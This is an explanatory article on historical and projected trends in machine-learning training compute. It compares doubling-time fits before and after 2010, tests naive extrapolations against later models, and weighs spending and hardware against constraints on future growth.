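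## The trend before 2010 and what it implies for forecasting

NETtalk, LeNet and TD-Gammon belong to a period when training compute grew slowly. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that it doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2009, and about every six months after that. The slow trend describes typical notable models before 2010 fairly well. A forecast that extended it to the following years would have been far too low, because most of the later growth came from rising spending.

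### Fitting the line

Training compute before 2010 covers about ten orders of magnitude, so a straight line through the raw figures would reflect little except the largest models. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithm of compute instead:

log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × year

On a logarithmic scale, steady doubling looks like a straight line. The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year, and the doubling time in years is 0.301 ÷ b, because 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. For 19 models from 1952 to 2009, the line rises from about 3 × 10⁴ FLOP to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which is 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, or annual growth of 48 percent.

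| Models | Period | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 months | 16.2 to 31.3 | 0.77 |
| Record-setting only | 1952–2009 | 10 | 19.9 months | 14.4 to 30.4 | 0.83 |
| All | 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 months | 15.6 to 25.0 | 0.83 |
| All | 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 months | 5.0 to 6.2 | 0.70 |
| All | 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 months | 4.9 to 6.7 | 0.58 |

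R² is the share of the variation in the logarithm of compute that the line accounts for. Over nearly six decades, even a loose trend accounts for most of that variation. With an R² of 0.77, the 19 models would typically lie a factor of 30 or more above or below the line if they were evenly spaced in time.

The intervals come from a bootstrap, which shows how much the result depends on which models are in the sample. The team drew 1,000 new samples from the original models, allowing repeats. They multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2 to account for errors, then fitted a line to each sample. The middle 95 percent of the resulting doubling times ran from 16.2 to 31.3 months.

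A factor of 2 is a small allowance for error in the estimates for early models. But in a trend fitted to 19 evenly spaced models, even a single error as large as the 23-fold gap for the 1989 zip-code network would change the doubling time by only about a third of a month.

The paper gives three doubling times for the period. The fit in the table is 21.3 months, the abstract rounds this to 20, and the conclusion gives 18. The 18-month figure is within the 95 percent interval but matches none of the fits in the table, so 21.3 is the better number to quote.

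### How little a few models can show

Growth estimates based on only two or three famous networks can vary widely depending on which networks are chosen. The table below uses the values that Epoch AI listed in August 2026, except in the last row.

| From | To | Change in compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk (1987) | LeNet-5 (1998) | 100 times higher | 20.6 months |
| NETtalk (1987) | TD-Gammon (1992) | 643 times higher | 6.3 months |
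| TD-Gammon (1992) | LeNet-5 (1998) | 6.4 times lower | None |
| Zip-code network (1989), listed value | LeNet-5 (1998) | 1.9 times higher | 119 months |
| Zip-code network (1989), recalculated value | LeNet-5 (1998) | 43 times higher | 19.7 months |

The close match between the first row and the fitted trend is luck. Replacing LeNet-5 with TD-Gammon changes the estimated growth in the 1990s from slow to roughly the pace of the 2010s. The estimate also depends on what counts as training. If TD-Gammon's total included only the learning, not the evaluation of moves, the doubling time in the second row would be 8.9 months.

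A single doubtful entry can greatly change the estimated trend. In the last two rows, compute within the LeNet family doubled either every ten years or every 20 months, depending on which figure for the zip-code network is right.

Training compute also varies enormously among models from the same year. Epoch AI lists a 1992 network for predicting how cancer drugs work at 53 million FLOP. TD-Gammon, also from 1992, used about 340,000 times as much. At the pre-2010 growth rate, the training compute of the typical notable model would have taken more than 30 years to grow by that factor.

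### Why growth was slow, and when it sped up

OpenAI found a similar break in its smaller dataset, in which training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012 and every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. The earlier rate is close to that of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip of a given size doubles about every two years.

OpenAI thought the slow growth probably came from limits on the computing power available for these experiments and on how much people were willing to spend on scaling them up. It saw little effect from the "AI winters", the periods when funding for AI and interest in it fell.

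The early networks fit this account. NETtalk, the two LeNet networks of 1989 and Tesauro's raw-board networks each trained on a single minicomputer or workstation for two weeks at most. If researchers keep using one machine for a few days or weeks, training compute grows only about as fast as the machines improve. This could also explain why the trend shows so little effect from the AI winters, since a project that needed only one ordinary computer could continue without a large grant.

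OpenAI dates the change to 2012, the year of AlexNet. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010, because AlexNet's main ingredients were already in use. Researchers had trained convolutional networks on graphics processors (GPUs) by 2006 and a network with 100 million parameters on GPUs by 2009. By 2010 there were networks about as deep as AlexNet, and neural networks were beating older methods on some tasks. Between 2009 and early 2012, specialists in speech recognition also came to expect major advances from deep learning. The choice of year has almost no effect on the later doubling time, which is 5.6 months from 2010 and 5.7 months from 2012.

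Growth in model size did not accelerate at the same time. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* reports that the number of parameters grew at a fairly stable rate through 2011 and 2012. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that parameter counts doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 to 2021, but that those of language models doubled every four to eight months after a jump between 2016 and 2018.

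If compute grew about 4.4-fold a year while parameters grew only 1.4- to 1.6-fold, compute per parameter grew about threefold a year. Under the counting formula, that growth must come from more training examples, more passes, or more connections sharing each parameter. The comparison is rough because the two datasets contain different models, but it suggests that someone tracking only model size around 2012 could have missed the break.

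### Testing the trend as a forecast

Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2010 had extended the pre-2010 trend from 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, with a doubling time of 21.3 months. The forecast for September 2012 would have been about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. AlexNet, published that month, used 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 800 times as much. The forecast for July 2025 would have been about 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Grok 4, which xAI released that month, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly six billion times as much.

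The 95 percent interval would not have helped, because even its fastest rate, a doubling time of 16.2 months, gives a forecast of only 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for July 2025. A bootstrap measures uncertainty about the slope, assuming the same trend continues, so it leaves out the chance that the trend ends.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair, because the line describes typical notable models, while AlexNet was large for its time and Grok 4 was the largest known training run. A fairer test is to compare the old line with the one that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to all models from 2010 to 2022, which ends at about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Extended to the same date, the old line gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, too low by a factor of nearly three million. The trend for record-setting models is little better at predicting the largest runs. It gives about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for July 2025.

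Extending OpenAI's fast trend would instead have produced a forecast that was far too high. A doubling time of 3.4 months starting from AlexNet gives about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP by July 2025, some 35,000 times more than Grok 4 used. The 5.6-month doubling time from the 2022 paper gives 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a sixth of what Grok 4 used.

The gap between the doubling times of 3.4 and 5.6 months comes largely from the years each team studied. Sevilla and colleagues' own data give 3.7 months from AlexNet to the end of 2017. Companies had started a few exceptionally large projects around 2016, such as the Go program AlphaGo, and a trend line fitted to data that ended soon afterward made the increase look like a lasting rate.

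### Which models are in the sample

People chose the 19 early models decades later, partly for their fame, and the database has since gained some much larger systems. Epoch AI now lists a neural language model from 2000 at 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about a thousand times above the trend line for its date. Two language models that Google published in 2007 used 7.7 × 10¹⁷ and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The larger one ran on 1,500 processors and is nearly 20,000 times above the line. It used three times as much compute as AlexNet, and no later model on the list used more until January 2013.

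The Google models show that in 2007 a rich company could already use far more training compute than the trend predicted. The slow growth therefore reflected the budgets and habits of the mostly academic groups in the sample, not a technical limit. A forecaster who asked how much a large company could afford to spend on training, and why it might want to, would have had a better chance of anticipating the growth of the 2010s than one who extended the trend line.

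The additional models barely change the fit. Epoch AI's list has compute figures for 61 models from 1952 to 2009, about three times as many as in the original analysis. A line fitted to all 61 gives a doubling time of about 21 months and a value of about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for 2010. Without the two Google models, the doubling time is about 23 months.

The longer list raises doubts about treating the whole period as one trend. A perceptron from 1960, at 720 million FLOP, held the record until NETtalk in 1987. For the 14 listed models from 1957 to 1986, the fitted doubling time is about five years, and the data are too scattered to rule out zero growth. From NETtalk to the end of 2009, the doubling time is about 15 months. These rates are rough, and splitting the data at NETtalk is only one option. But compute may have begun to grow faster in the late 1980s, when backpropagation spread, and sped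 up again after 2010.

ALVINN, a network that steered a vehicle, appears on OpenAI's chart and was counted among the record-setting models in 2022, but it isn't on Epoch AI's August 2026 list. That list covers only part of the database, so ALVINN may still be in the full version.

Sevilla and colleagues had expected a larger sample to make the pre-2010 doubling time slightly longer, because obscure, low-compute papers are easier to find from recent decades than from earlier ones. If such papers were added equally in every period, the whole line would move down and its slope would stay the same. The 61-model fit shows no clear change in the doubling time, perhaps because the database gained very large early systems as well as small ones.

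They also acknowledged that their idea of a notable model favors large and recent systems, and that this raises the estimated doubling times. If the preference for large systems is strongest in recent years, it seems more likely to shorten them, since it would make the trend line steeper. Neither effect comes close to explaining the break, because selection would have to raise growth from 48 percent a year to more than fourfold a year.

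### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

Training compute can grow because a dollar buys more computation or because developers spend more. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) separated the two for 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. GPU performance per dollar grew by about 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, and spending on final training runs grew by about 0.5. Spending therefore accounted for roughly four-fifths of the growth in training compute.

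Epoch AI's newest estimates show a similar division. Its *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, puts growth in training compute for the leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020, a doubling time of 5.2 months. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold a year. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured growth in compute.

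If spending stopped growing and chips kept improving 1.49-fold a year, training compute would double about every 21 months, nearly the same rate as before 2010. The match is partly a coincidence, but forecasters can still use the years before 2010 as a rough guide to how fast compute grows when budgets are flat and hardware keeps getting cheaper.

Listed training compute rose about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, doubling every 5.8 months, though several researchers have expected spending to slow. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis that described growth as stalling after 2018, and a 2022 report that called the pace unsustainable and suggested a slowdown might have begun. Epoch AI's 2023 study projected that spending on the most expensive runs would grow only about 1.6-fold a year from 2025.

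Those early warnings about a slowdown were premature, but the sums involved are now much larger, and recent work identifies more specific limits:

- **Length of training runs.** Training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers used more chips to compensate.
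- **Supply of chips.** Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. Leading developers can grow faster than the total for only a few more years.
- **Electric power.** Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, projected that the leading system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. They expected power to be the main constraint, though developers could spread a training run over several sites.

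*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs can grow roughly 10,000-fold further before power and other limits intervene. It projects that they will reach that point well within a decade, and at fivefold growth a year it would take less than six years.

Reaching the first two limits would slow growth without bringing back the old trend, because even threefold growth a year means a doubling time of under eight months. A return to a 21-month doubling time would require spending to level off, which depends on what developers can earn. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that exponential growth in compute may not last if the revenue from scaling has an upper bound or rises too slowly. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer gain a larger share of the world's chips, fourfold growth a year would require the industry to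 more than double its capital spending every year. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so Epoch considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

Small differences in the assumed growth rate compound quickly. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits growth of about 3.5-fold a year to 12 leading models since AlexNet, well below Epoch AI's current estimate for language models. The paper's three scenarios for the largest training run in 2035 range from about 10³¹ to more than 10³⁵ FLOP.

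A slowdown might also be hard to see at first. Epoch AI has little compute data for closed models released since early 2025, and in July 2026 its largest known training run was still Grok 4, then a year old. The fivefold rate is an average since 2020, so it could stay high for some time after growth began to slow.
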